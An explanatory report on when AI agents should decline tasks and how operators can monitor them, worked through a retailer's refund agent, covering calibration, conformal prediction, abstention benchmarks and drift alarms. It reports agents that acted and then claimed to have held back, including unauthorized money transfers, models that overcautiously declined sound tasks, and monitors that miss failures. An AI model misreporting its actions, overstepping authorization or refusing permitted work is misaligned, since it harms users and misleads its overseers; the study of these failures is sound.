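If an agent's confidence contained no information, the curve would be flat, and declining cases would not make the rest safer. The refund agent's curve slopes upward before and after the change, so its confidence is still useful. But the best coverage has moved from 95% to 80%, and the retailer can't see this until it checks some new decisions and redraws the curve.

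The curve depends only on how the agent ranks its decisions, while Chow's rule needs the actual chance of error. If an agent assigns 90% confidence to decisions that are right 97% of the time, it would decline all of them under a 6.7% error threshold. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that language models' probabilities are often badly calibrated but still help predict which answers are right. The retailer can therefore group last month's decisions by stated confidence, measure the error rate in each group, and apply Chow's rule to those rates. This corrects poor calibration until the environment changes and the measured rates go out of date too.

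Agents also make several decisions per case. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that researchers developed this theory for single-step tasks, whereas an agent's uncertainty accumulates and its earlier actions may be irreversible. Suppose the refund agent has a 2% chance of error at each of its five steps. If it applies the threshold to each step separately, it never declines, although the chance of at least one error is 9.6%. It should estimate the chance of error for the whole refund before it pays.

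### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that doesn't require the agent's probabilities to be accurate. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes the usual version, which starts with cases that have known answers and weren't used to build the model. Each case gets a score for how badly its right answer fits the model's prediction. For refunds, the score could be one minus the probability the agent assigned to the right answer.

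The retailer then chooses α, the share of cases on which it can accept a miss. If it chooses 1.6%, it sorts the scores of last month's 10,000 requests from lowest to highest and sets the cutoff at the 9,840th. For a new request, the agent keeps every answer that scores at or below the cutoff. It acts if it keeps only "pay" or only "refuse", and declines if it keeps both.

If the agent's probabilities match the three groups above, the cutoff is 0.7, so the agent keeps any answer with a probability of at least 30%. For each of the five doubtful requests, it assigns 70% to one answer and 30% to the other, so it keeps both and declines. For each of the other 95, it keeps only one answer and acts. In this example, conformal prediction and Chow's rule lead the agent to decline the same five requests.

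The guarantee assumes that the new case and the old ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the old scores, so its chance of falling within the cutoff is about 1 − α, or 98.4% here. This holds even if the agent's probabilities are poor, although the agent will then decline more often.

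The 1.6% is an average over all requests, including those the agent declines. When the agent keeps both answers, it can't miss the right one, so every miss is among the 95 requests in every 100 that it acts on. With at most 1.6 misses per 100 requests, the error rate on those 95 is at most 1.7%.

After the rule about discount codes, the new requests are no longer exchangeable with last month's. The agent keeps the same answers, but it now misses on 6.5 requests in 100. Gibbs and Candès describe an existing correction that gives more weight to old cases resembling the new ones. It requires a good estimate of how the mix of cases has changed and assumes that the right answer to each case hasn't. It could therefore help when electronics become more common, but not when the policy changes.

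### What the adaptive version restores

Gibbs and Candès propose adjusting the method after each result. The value of α for the next case is

next α = current α + γ × (target α − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the agent failed to keep the right answer and 0 if it kept it, and γ sets how quickly the method reacts. In their experiments, the target is 10% and γ is 0.005. Each miss lowers the current α by 0.0045, so the next cutoff is looser and the method keeps more answers. Each success raises α by 0.0005. The two balance when one case in ten is a miss.

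The tests of this method used stock prices and county votes in the 2020 US presidential election. The version without adjustments failed badly for the shares of Fannie Mae, a mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed close to its target. The election test ordered about 3,000 counties from east to west, roughly as results come in on election night. Only the version without adjustments fell well short of 90% when the count moved into a new time zone.

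The adaptive guarantee holds however the environment changes, but it covers only the long-run average. Over T cases, the average miss rate can differ from the target by at most about 1/(γT). For the refund agent, with a target of 1.6% and the same γ, the exact formula gives a limit of about 198/T. After a month of 10,000 requests, the average could still be two percentage points above the target, and guaranteeing a gap of no more than 0.2 points would take about ten months. A larger γ tightens the limit but makes the agent overreact to each miss. With γ at 0.05, a single miss could make it decline roughly the next 40 requests.

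An agent can also meet an average target while acting on cases it should decline. After the rule about discount codes, the refund agent could reach its 1.6% target by acting on 14% of the requests in the middle group and declining the rest, even though each one it acts on has a 38% chance of error. That may be tolerable for $60 refunds, but meeting the average is little reassurance when an agent can delete a database.

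The bigger obstacle for the retailer is that the method needs the right answer after every case. Once the agent works alone, staff might check a random 20 requests a day, or about 7,200 a year. If the method updated only on those, then even after a year it would guarantee only that the average was within 2.7 percentage points of the 1.6% target. Gibbs and Candès acknowledge that in many settings answers arrive late or in batches, and leave this as an open problem.

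### How well agents decline in tests

All these methods assume that the agent's confidence falls when something is wrong. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 17 models recognize when not to act. Its benchmark contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated work environments. The tasks in each pair differ by one change to the instruction, the data or the tools. The agent should carry out one task and decline the other, by refusing or asking for clarification.

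In about half of the pairs, the agent is asked to change something, for example by sending an email. Software checks whether it took the action, and another language model judges whether its final message amounts to declining. In the other pairs, the agent is asked only for information, so the language model alone judges the response. *Paired accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always declines scores zero, and one that chooses at random can't score above 25% on average.

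Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, tied with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4% given each score's margin of about 5.5 points either way. The average was 45.7%, and GPT-4o scored lowest at 33.0%. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but on only 59.1% of those they should have declined. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at declining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

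Here are the eight kinds of problem, with invented refund examples and the average paired accuracy across the 17 models:

| Problem | Refund example | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence | The order system and the carrier give different delivery dates | 28% |
| Conflicting constraints | A customer wants a full $60 refund that doesn't exceed $50 | 33% |
| High stakes without good justification | An employee asks for refunds for everyone who bought a kettle | 36% |
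| Ambiguous request | "Sort out my order" could mean a refund or a replacement | 39% |
| Missing detail | A customer has two orders and doesn't say which one | 51% |
| Risk that emerges during the work | The order record contains a fraud warning | 55% |
| Failure of a necessary tool | The order system is down | 56% |
| Tools that can't do the job | A customer wants store credit, but the agent can only refund cards | 67% |

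Conflicting evidence was the hardest problem and the one a changing environment is most likely to cause. In one task, a file's own details gave the approved version as 2024, while a registry gave it as 2025. An agent faces the same kind of conflict when its instructions disagree with published policy. In another task, a location record put a person on foot in two places about 7 km apart within ten minutes. None of the models tested flagged the discrepancy, and some relied on a checking tool that compared only the times. The retailer's software check on policy versions is therefore much safer than relying on the agent to notice a mismatch.

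In three of the eight categories, the problem appears only in what a tool returns. In 74% of the failures there, the agent had already received the relevant result and went ahead anyway, so failing to notice the problem wasn't the main difficulty. The models were also no more careful when the task would change something, although Chow's rule requires more caution when an error is more serious. They declined correctly on 58.5% of those tasks and on 61.8% of the tasks that asked only for information.

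Liu, Zhang and colleagues sorted the runs in which the agent should have declined into four outcomes. The agent declined properly in 59.9% and simply went ahead in 19.7%. In 17.8%, it took no action but didn't report a problem, so a user wouldn't know the task needed attention. In the remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, it acted and then claimed to have held back. For example, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 transferred $500 without authorization after acknowledging that a required check was unavailable. In another task, three models, including GPT-5.1, tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held $4,825.33. So the retailer should use its payment records, not the agent's messages, to count declined refunds.

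Models that got better at carrying out tasks didn't reliably get better at declining them. Newer Claude and Gemini models declined more accurately than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models mostly improved on the tasks they should carry out and got worse on the ones they should decline. Within a given pair of tasks, a model that succeeded at the first was slightly less likely to decline the second correctly.

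Opus 4.7 scored 64.1% when the researchers ran it in different agent software, so 59.5% is not a firm ceiling even for the models tested. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, have all since been superseded. The researchers released the software that generates the tasks, so a retailer can generate new tasks and test a newer model on them.

A more important limitation for volatile work is that nothing outside the agent changes during a benchmark task. Every problem is present from the start, where a careful agent could find it. When nobody has told the agent about a new policy, the request contains no sign of it, so agents will probably do worse on such changes than on any row of the table.

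### When Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers real use instead of planted problems, drawing on about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty.

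Claude Code most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify vague requests (13%), ask for missing credentials or access (12%), and get approval before acting (11%). A refund agent would rarely need to offer a choice of approaches. More importantly, the list doesn't include Claude Code suspecting that the rules or tools had changed, although it isn't exhaustive.

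Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which it proposes a plan before starting, may affect how often it stops. The data come from one product that people use mostly for programming, and Claude itself labeled the sessions and the reasons. When users interrupted Claude Code, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and a question from the agent might have made some of those interruptions unnecessary.

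Complexity is also a poor guide to change, since a new returns policy doesn't make a refund request look any more complex.

An agent's ability to stop on its own matters more as people supervise it less. New users let Claude Code run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they were still watching. But code is easier to check than a lost-parcel claim, so the retailer can't rely as much on people watching and interrupting the agent.

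### Telling the agent to stop, or making it stop

The easiest remedy is to include an instruction about quitting. Bonagiri and colleagues ran 12 models through 144 simulated tasks in which a well-meaning user leaves out something important. One group of runs used ordinary instructions, a second added that the agent could quit at any time, and a third listed situations in which it *must* quit, such as when it needed more information to act safely.

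Allowing agents to quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the explicit list raised it by 0.40. Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03. In one example, a user asked the agent to send their entire Bitcoin balance to an address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. With just permission to quit, the agent noticed the ambiguity but sent the money to the first address anyway, whereas with the explicit list it stopped and asked.

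The results varied greatly by model. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2, and it quit 72% of the tasks. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the explicit list. GPT-4o became much safer, but its helpfulness score fell by about 0.3 points.

The agents could quit often and remain almost as helpful, but their helpfulness averaged only 1.0 out of 3 to begin with, so they didn't lose much good work by quitting. Every task was also risky and underspecified, so the experiment can't show how often the same instruction would stop an agent during ordinary work. Nearly any refund could turn out to be wrong, and an agent that took the list literally might decline them all.

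Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested a similar remedy on tasks of both kinds. They added a strict clause in which they told the agent to check each request for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, and to refuse or ask if it found any. Gemini 3 Flash's paired accuracy rose from 40.1% to 62.9%, above the best score in the main test. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 36.9% to 58.2%. But Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, fell from 59.1% to 51.2% and declined 40.7% of sound tasks, up from 18.8%.

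An instruction can move an agent along its risk-coverage curve toward lower coverage, which helps an agent that acts too readily and harms one that already declines too much. To improve the curve itself, the agent must distinguish good cases from bad ones more accurately. The strict clause seems to have helped the first two models do this, perhaps because the people who wrote it knew which problems the test contained. Opus 4.7's ability to distinguish them barely changed.

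Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend a checkpoint in the software between the agent and its tools. Before a tool runs, the checkpoint checks that the request includes every required detail. For actions that need approval, a separate language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user has clearly authorized that specific action. The software also checks the state of the system, for example whether a server has restarted before the agent reports success. If something is missing, the agent asks for it, makes one limited check or hands the case to a person.

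They tested seven models on 144 scenarios of their own about personnel records and computer infrastructure. The agent should stop in 120 of these and proceed in the other 24, where the user has clearly authorized the action. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of hazardous requests that the system stopped, and the second is the share of authorized requests that it carried out.

| Model | No policy | Policy in the instructions | Checkpoint |
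|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

With the policy in its instructions, GPT-4o carried out only one of the 24 authorized requests, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The two Gemini models in the study improved on both measures. A retailer therefore can't predict how a cautious instruction will affect its agent without testing. The checkpoint was more consistent, stopping between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous requests for every model. It also always names the missing item, which should help staff review declined cases faster.

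The comparison probably makes the checkpoint look more effective than it is. The "no policy" condition was hardly neutral, because its instructions told the agent to proceed efficiently and not to delay. The checkpoint also looks for the same three kinds of gap that the researchers used to write the scenarios. They produced the 144 scenarios by rewording 24 originals, so the 24 authorized requests apparently come from only four originals. The difference between 79% and 92% is three requests, which is too few to rank the models.

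A checkpoint also detects only what someone has set it up to detect. The one in the study wouldn't detect a new returns policy, but the retailer's comparison of policy versions before each payment, which is the same kind of checkpoint, would.

### What needless stops cost

In the refund example, acting on a request with a 1% chance of error costs 60 cents on average, so sending it to staff wastes $3.40. Across all 95 sound requests, the average waste is about $3. Acting on one of the five risky requests costs $14 more than having staff review it, so correctly declining one saves enough to cover between four and five needless reviews.

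Sound requests outnumber risky ones by 19 to 1, so that is less generous than it sounds. The next table applies the published rates to 100 refunds and gives the saving compared with an agent that never declines. The rates come from two benchmarks with different tasks, so the table illustrates the trade-off and doesn't rank the models.

| Agent | Risky cases declined | Sound cases declined | Saving per 100 refunds |
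|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | 100% | 0% | $70 |
| GPT-4o with the checkpoint | 90% | 8% | $39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the strict clause | 75% | 12% | $20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 5% | $15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79% | 19% | $1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the checkpoint | 91% | 25% | −$8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with the strict clause | 93% | 41% | −$52 |

Opus 4.7 tied for first in the benchmark but would save the retailer almost nothing. Paired accuracy gives equal weight to acting and declining. That is reasonable when half the cases are bad, but only one in twenty of the retailer's refunds is bad. If an error cost $600, the ranking would change a lot, because even requests with a 1% chance of error would be worth reviewing.

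Needless stops also use up time that staff need for risky requests. At Opus 4.7's rates, more than 70 refunds a day would go to staff who can review 50. Once the queue is full, each extra case delays another one and so costs more than $4. The retailer should then raise the threshold until only the riskiest 50 requests a day reach staff. A sudden increase in declined cases is also a less useful warning if the agent declines many on a normal day.

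Asking the customer can be cheaper than involving staff. If a question costs 50 cents to handle and the answer cuts the chance of error from 30% to 2%, the total expected cost is $1.70, compared with $4 for a review. This works when a customer has forgotten to say which order they mean, but not when a customer is lying about a lost parcel, because they will lie again.

Some stops that look needless protect the retailer when a rule changes without the agent knowing. Sending the middle group to staff costs an extra $15 per 100 requests in calm times, but saves $282 per 100 while the rule about discount codes is in force and the agent doesn't know about it. This is worthwhile if the agent works under an outdated rule of this kind more than 5% of the time, or about 18 days a year. Four such changes that each went unnoticed for a week would add up to 28 days. But the agent would then send 67 requests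 a day to staff, so the retailer would have to pay for more reviewers all year to be ready for those four weeks.

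## Raising an alarm when the whole domain changes

Instead of paying extra reviewers all year to be ready for four bad weeks, the retailer could try to detect quickly when one begins. A single declined request won't show this, because the agent handles each request in a separate run. If it finds two delivery dates for a parcel, it can only pass that request to staff. If it finds the same conflict in forty runs in one day, the carrier has probably changed how it keeps its records, and every lost-parcel claim is in doubt. To report trouble in the *domain*, which here means all of the retailer's refund requests and the rules and systems they depend on, the retailer has to add up what the agent finds in separate runs.

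### What to count

| Signal | What the retailer records each day | A change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at tool results | How often a result differs from what the agent predicted before the call | A wrong result that looks ordinary |
| Failed calls | Share of tool calls that return an error | A tool that returns the wrong date without an error |
| Disagreement between runs | How often two runs decide the same request differently | Anything that misleads both runs |
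| Abstention rate | Share of requests the agent passes to staff, normally 5% | A rule that nobody has given the agent |
| Human corrections | How often staff overturn the agent's suggestion on those requests | Errors confined to requests the agent settles alone |
| Broken assumptions | Entries on the dependency list that fail a check during a run | Anything that isn't on the list |

Failed calls and broken assumptions are the easiest signals to interpret because they can be traced to a particular tool or rule. A higher abstention rate could have many causes, including more badly written requests.

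A model can also help staff list the assumptions. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work by typing commands into a computer. They had GPT-5.5 read successful runs and list the unstated assumptions each one had relied on, such as permission to write to a folder. They then changed the environment to break one of these assumptions while keeping the task possible. On the main set of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84% to 53%. The drop is partly by design, because they kept only changes that defeated a known solution. But it shows that a model can find assumptions that matter, so the retailer could have one read last month's successful refunds and suggest assumptions that its staff left out.

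The statistical method is much the same for every signal. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends turning each completed interaction into a score, estimating how the score normally behaves, and applying a rule that detects lasting departures from that behavior. Xie's suggested scores include human corrections, calibration and agreement with outside feedback. After an alarm, the retailer should also distrust the agent's confidence thresholds, since it set them under the old conditions.

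### CUSUM, step by step

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard rule for such alarms. Every day, software takes yesterday's sum, adds today's figure and subtracts a fixed allowance. If the result is negative, the sum goes back to zero:

new sum = max(0, old sum + today's figure − allowance)

The alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a chosen threshold. Here is the refund agent's abstention rate over five days, with an allowance of 6 percentage points and an alarm above 5:

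| Day | Abstention rate | Rate minus allowance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8% | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 9% | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 8% | 2 | 7 |

The alarm sounds on day five. None of these days is alarming alone, but three high days in a row are much less likely to be chance. The sum returns to zero because a quiet month would otherwise make it so negative that it could hide a later rise.

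If the rate rose to 6% and stayed exactly there, the alarm would never sound, because each day would add nothing. In practice, with 333 requests a day, the rate varies randomly by about 1.3 points from day to day, so a chance run of high days would trigger the alarm after about 25 days on average.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the usual advice, which is to set the allowance above the normal level by half the rise you want to detect quickly. The retailer's allowance is one point above the normal 5%, so it suits a rise of two points, to 7%. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, adds that a smaller allowance is better for small shifts but detects large ones more slowly.

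Designers compare settings by their average run length, which SAS, a maker of statistical software, defines as the expected number of samples before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. These are rough figures for the refund agent, assuming that requests are independent:

| Allowance and threshold | False alarms at a steady 5% | Delay after a rise to 6% | Delay after a rise to 8% |
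|---|---|---|---|
| 6, alarm above 5 | One in several years | 25 days | 3 days |
| 5.5, alarm above 5 | One or two a year | 10 days | 2 to 3 days |
| 5.5, alarm above 8.7 | One in several years | 17 days | 4 days |

The best setting depends on what happens after an alarm. If staff respond by reviewing 50 recent cases for $200, the retailer can tolerate a false alarm every month. If they review every refund instead, each unnecessary day costs $733, so false alarms should be much rarer. It makes sense to use two alarms, a sensitive one that triggers the $200 review and a less sensitive one that stops payments.

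### Clocks and baselines

Some alarms give evidence less weight as time passes, for example by halving its weight every few minutes. In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) tested one such alarm on 20 recorded runs of a coding agent, changing only the time between actions. With a second or less between actions, the alarm came on in every run and stayed on. With a minute between actions, it came on in one run, and with longer gaps it never came on. A CUSUM that counted actions instead of time gave identical results at every speed, although it fired very often.

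The retailer should therefore count failures per request or per call. An alarm that fades by the hour would probably go off too rarely at night and too often in the week after Christmas.

The normal level can also change. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, compared alarms that use a fixed baseline with alarms that update it from recent data. The fixed alarms flagged normal change as trouble, while the updating ones missed trouble that grew slowly enough for the baseline to follow it. They conjecture that this trade-off applies to every monitor. A reasonable compromise for the retailer is to keep the baseline fixed until a person has looked at why the level moved and agreed to a new one. If growth in electronics has raised the abstention rate to 6%, the owner can decide to accept that as the new baseline.

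### Auditing finished cases

If the return window shrinks and nobody tells the agent, it still declines 5% of requests, so the sum stays near zero. Its tool calls succeed, its results look normal, and two runs on the same request agree. If a manager announced the change only in a meeting, the check on policy versions misses it too, and only an audit of finished cases will reliably show that the agent is now wrong.

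The earlier sample of 20 finished requests a day, which costs $80, is enough to detect this change. Staff normally find 0.6 errors a day in the sample. Under the shorter window, the error rate is 12.7% and they find about 2.5 a day. With an allowance of 1.5 errors a day and an alarm threshold of 2, CUSUM gives a false alarm about once every nine months and catches this change after about three days on average. At $1,940 a day, the retailer loses about $5,800 before the alarm, a tenth of what it would lose in a full month.

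Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the error rate doubled from 3% to 6%, the same alarm would take nearly three weeks to go off. A larger sample would shorten the delay, but staff can review only 50 requests a day and already receive 17, which leaves room for only about 13 audits beyond the current sample.

The sample has to be random, and someone should draw it after the agent has finished. If staff audited only the requests the agent was unsure about, they would miss its confident errors. The auditors also need the current policy. Auditors who missed the same policy change as the agent's owner will mark every outdated refund as correct.

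### Alarms that learn what to watch

Each of these alarms tracks a number that somebody chose in advance. A new kind of fraud might first appear as an odd phrase in customers' messages, which nobody would have thought to count. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, October 2026) presents an approach for streams of text or images.

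The software starts with a small calibration set of normal cases. Before each new case arrives, it guesses from past cases what might have changed and turns the guess into a score, such as yes or no to the question "Is this a gift?" It then places an imaginary bet that the new case will score higher than the calibration cases do on average. Its wealth follows this rule:

new wealth = (1 + old wealth) × (1 + λ × r)

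Here r is the new case's score minus the calibration average, λ is the size of the bet, and the 1 in the first bracket is a new unit of money added with each case. If nothing has changed, r averages about zero however good the guesses are, so wealth grows by about one unit per case. If the alarm is set to sound at a wealth of 10,000, a false alarm therefore takes at least about 10,000 cases on average, or a month for the retailer.

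Suppose 3 of 30 calibration requests concern gifts, λ is 0.5 and the current wealth is 20. If the next request concerns a gift, r is 0.9 and wealth rises to about 30. If it doesn't, r is −0.1 and wealth stays at about 20. If the share of gift requests rises to 30% after Christmas, these gains compound, and wealth passes 10,000 roughly 100 requests after the software starts checking whether each request concerns a gift.

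Thirty calibration cases were enough to keep false alarms under control in the experiments. One experiment used restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. In the fastest practical method, a language model proposed questions about the reviews, and it soon proposed one about whether they mentioned ambiance. This method detected the change sooner than a fixed alarm whose designers knew ambiance would change but described it with example texts.

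The third experiment used clinical notes that an AI system drafted at a hospital in the 60 days before and after a known model update. The adaptive alarms again beat the fixed ones, but the methods that compared whole texts detected the change faster this time, probably because the update altered the notes in many ways at once. The update also appears to have improved the notes, as doctors less often had to restructure them or delete irrelevant content. A harmless change can therefore set off an alarm, as it would in the gift example, so someone still has to check whether the agent is making more errors. Like the population stability index, the method also misses the shorter return window if it monitors only customers' messages, though it might detect the change from the comments staff write when they correct the agent.

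### The boiling frog experiment

Slow change is a problem for any alarm that compares the present with what is normal. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, measured how slow a change must be to go undetected. Hong used four simulated robots that had learned to move, and for each one trained a separate model to predict its next sensor readings. Large prediction errors should indicate a change, much like surprising tool results for the refund agent. After 300 normal steps, Hong began to distort the robot's velocity readings, and three types of detector monitored the prediction errors for up to 700 more steps.

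When the distortion grew steadily, every type of detector went from almost never catching it to almost always catching it over a narrow range of growth rates. For one type, the growth rate at which this happened varied about tenfold depending on the detector's settings, but using a larger and more accurate prediction model hardly changed it. A more accurate model also makes smaller errors in normal times, so once the detector adjusts for that, the distortion is no easier to detect.

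When the distortion rose and fell in a regular cycle, no detector caught it at any strength. Hong attributes this to the highs and lows cancelling out. Part of the difference between steady and periodic drift is probably size, because steady drift keeps growing while periodic drift doesn't. In one comparison Hong set both to 0.01, but by the end of a run the steady drift had reached 7, while the periodic drift never exceeded 0.01. Size can't explain all of the difference, because detectors missed periodic drift as large as 0.5, while the more sensitive ones could catch steady drift that had only reached about 0.2.

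A one-legged robot called Hopper often fell before any detector raised an alarm. At one drift rate it fell after 25 steps on average, but the detector needed about 50 steps of evidence. Hopper is a fragile example, since it fell in about half of its runs even with almost no drift.

Hong says it is unknown whether these results extend beyond simulated movement, and a refund agent is very different from a robot that reads its sensors at every step. The threshold probably carries over, because any alarm that tolerates normal variation will also tolerate some real drift, as the abstention alarm above tolerates a rise to 6%. The failure to detect cycles is less likely to carry over, because a cycle like the Christmas season lasts for weeks, which gives a daily CUSUM plenty of time to react. Daily totals could still hide a fault that comes and goes within hours.

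The fall before the alarm is the result that applies best to the retailer. Alarms are useful against many small errors, but a single disaster like the deletion at PocketOS is over before evidence can add up, so the retailer has to rely on its caps and permissions to guard against one.

In Hong's experiments, CUSUM raised false alarms in over 95% of runs without drift because the prediction errors fluctuated even in normal conditions. The retailer's abstention rate may fluctuate too, for instance if Monday's requests are always harder. Before relying on an alarm, the retailer should test it on a year of old records and count the false alarms.

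### Monitors trained on healthy runs

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) is the closest test on language-model agents. It covers 2,823 runs, 770 of them by live agents with real tools. Dubey trained the monitors only on healthy runs. They predicted each step from the steps before it, using the agent's text, uncertainty and actions, and a CUSUM added up the prediction errors. Dubey then deliberately caused failures, for example by trapping the agent in a loop or giving it the wrong document.

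The main monitor caught 48% to 100% of loops across sets of real runs, but at most 20% of cases where the agent received the wrong document. Looping makes an agent behave strangely, but it can carry on quite normally with the wrong document. For the retailer, an outdated policy is much more like a wrong document than a loop.

The monitors also didn't transfer between models. Dubey calibrated one on runs by a Qwen model and used it on a Llama model doing the same tasks. Its AUC for telling failed runs from healthy ones was 0.53, barely better than chance, and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, the AUC rose to 0.89. A vendor's model update could make such a monitor useless at once, but the side-by-side retest would supply healthy runs for recalibrating it.

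Simple fixed checks did better. One recalculated the total in the agent's answer from the agent's tool results. Another confirmed that the agent had made every call the task required.

| Method | Failures caught | False alarms on healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculating totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculating totals and checking for required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Trained monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |

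Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these same runs, which gave the checks an advantage. On 120 new runs, they still caught 54% and 93%, with no false alarms on 64 healthy runs. By the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 5%. Software could also recalculate the answers to these tasks, which isn't possible for many others.

Software can partly check a refund agent's answers by confirming that the refund doesn't exceed the price, that the order belongs to the customer and that the agent looked up the carrier's record. A daily count of failed checks would make a good signal for CUSUM. But a refund that wrongly followed last month's policy would pass all three checks. Dubey notes that an incorrect but well-formed value can't be detected from the agent's behavior and needs an outside reference, which is the strongest reason to keep auditing. The monitors also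 missed slow drift away from the agent's goal.

### Can the agent judge the domain itself?

The agent reads details that daily statistics leave out. A customer might write, "I know your website says 30 days now, but I bought this in June." This message could reveal the new return window days before the audit does. The retailer could therefore give the agent a tool for reporting a suspected change, separate from declining the case. Each report would state what the agent expected, what it found, and which other requests might be affected. Software could then count reports that name the same rule or system.

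It is unclear whether agents would use such a tool well. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognized the changed condition in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 78% and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. The recognition rates are encouraging for reporting, because an agent that recognizes a change but can't adapt to it could still tell someone. Telling the models about the change in advance recovered 72% of the lost performance on average, so one agent's report might help the next run succeed. However, the recognition rates depend on another model's judgment, and in nearly every run the agent encountered the change directly, which it wouldn't do with a policy announced in a meeting.

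Other studies are less encouraging. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted solutions in the environment where agents would find them. In over 90% of attempts at one benchmark, agents saw documentation for a command that returned the complete solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. They may have overlooked its importance, although some might have considered using it cheating. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) tested situations where an action left the environment unchanged, and reported that many agents continued with their original plan.

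An agent's notes are not a reliable record of change either. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 20 models keep notes across 352 tasks, with 26 unannounced changes. After the first task affected by a change, no model had recorded more than 38% of the necessary updates. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, warns that saved advice can still sound fluent and authoritative after it has become wrong. If the refund agent's notes say "customers have 60 days," the agent may trust them in later runs over a customer who says otherwise.

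An agent that doesn't know about a rule also stays confident in decisions that break it, so it misjudges both the domain and its own competence. Training could make this worse by rewarding finished tasks but not useful reports. Singh and colleagues' training experiments offer some indirect evidence. Ordinary training raised a small model's success on unchanged tasks from 36% to 57%, but on changed tasks only from 7% to 11%. When half of the training tasks had changed environments, success on new changed tasks reached 28% to 30%. These figures measure how well the model adapted, and the researchers didn't test whether training affects an agent's willingness to report.

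A short search found no published test in which agents judge how volatile a domain is, though one may exist. *AdaExploreBench* comes closest. It replaces one of the factors behind a hidden rule and reverses the effect of another, without telling the agent. The agent must describe which factors matter, and in which direction, before the change and again at the end. The score combines the share of reported changes that were real with the share of real changes that the agent reported. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, at 64%, while GPT-6 Sol scored 48% and GPT-6 Luna 10%. In 36% of the eligible episodes, agents gave the same description at the end as before the change.

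Gemini 3.8 Flash reported only 58% of the changes that occurred, though 83% of the changes it reported were real. A report from a model like this is worth investigating, but the lack of one is weak evidence that nothing has changed. The models also missed reversals more often than replacements. A shorter return window is closer to a reversal, since the age of the order still matters but now leads to a different answer.

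*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) offers some evidence on whether agents anticipate volatility. Agents managed a company's finances in a 132-month simulation, and most failures came around months 40 to 60, when conditions turned from good to bad. A human player had built up more than $150 million in cash before the downturn. Only one agent built a comparable reserve, and most stayed near their initial $15 million. They may not have expected a downturn, or they may have expected one and planned badly, so asking them directly what they expect would be more informative.

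The retailer can test an agent's alarms on its own records. Three years contain about 156 weeks and, if earlier years were like the last one, 12 policy changes. The retailer could show the agent each week's requests, tool results and staff corrections, without the policy documents, and ask whether the domain has changed. If the agent flags 9 of the 12 weeks with a change and 5% of the other 144, it raises 9 correct alarms and about 7 false ones. That would be accurate enough to trigger a $200 review, but not to stop payments. The retailer should also run a CUSUM on the same weeks, because an agent that detects only what the CUSUM catches adds little except an explanation.

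The agent's reports should be allowed to tighten its limits but never to loosen them. A customer who writes that the refund window is now 30 days may be right, but a fraudster might write that it is now 90 days to get a payment.

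## Taking work back from the agent, and returning it

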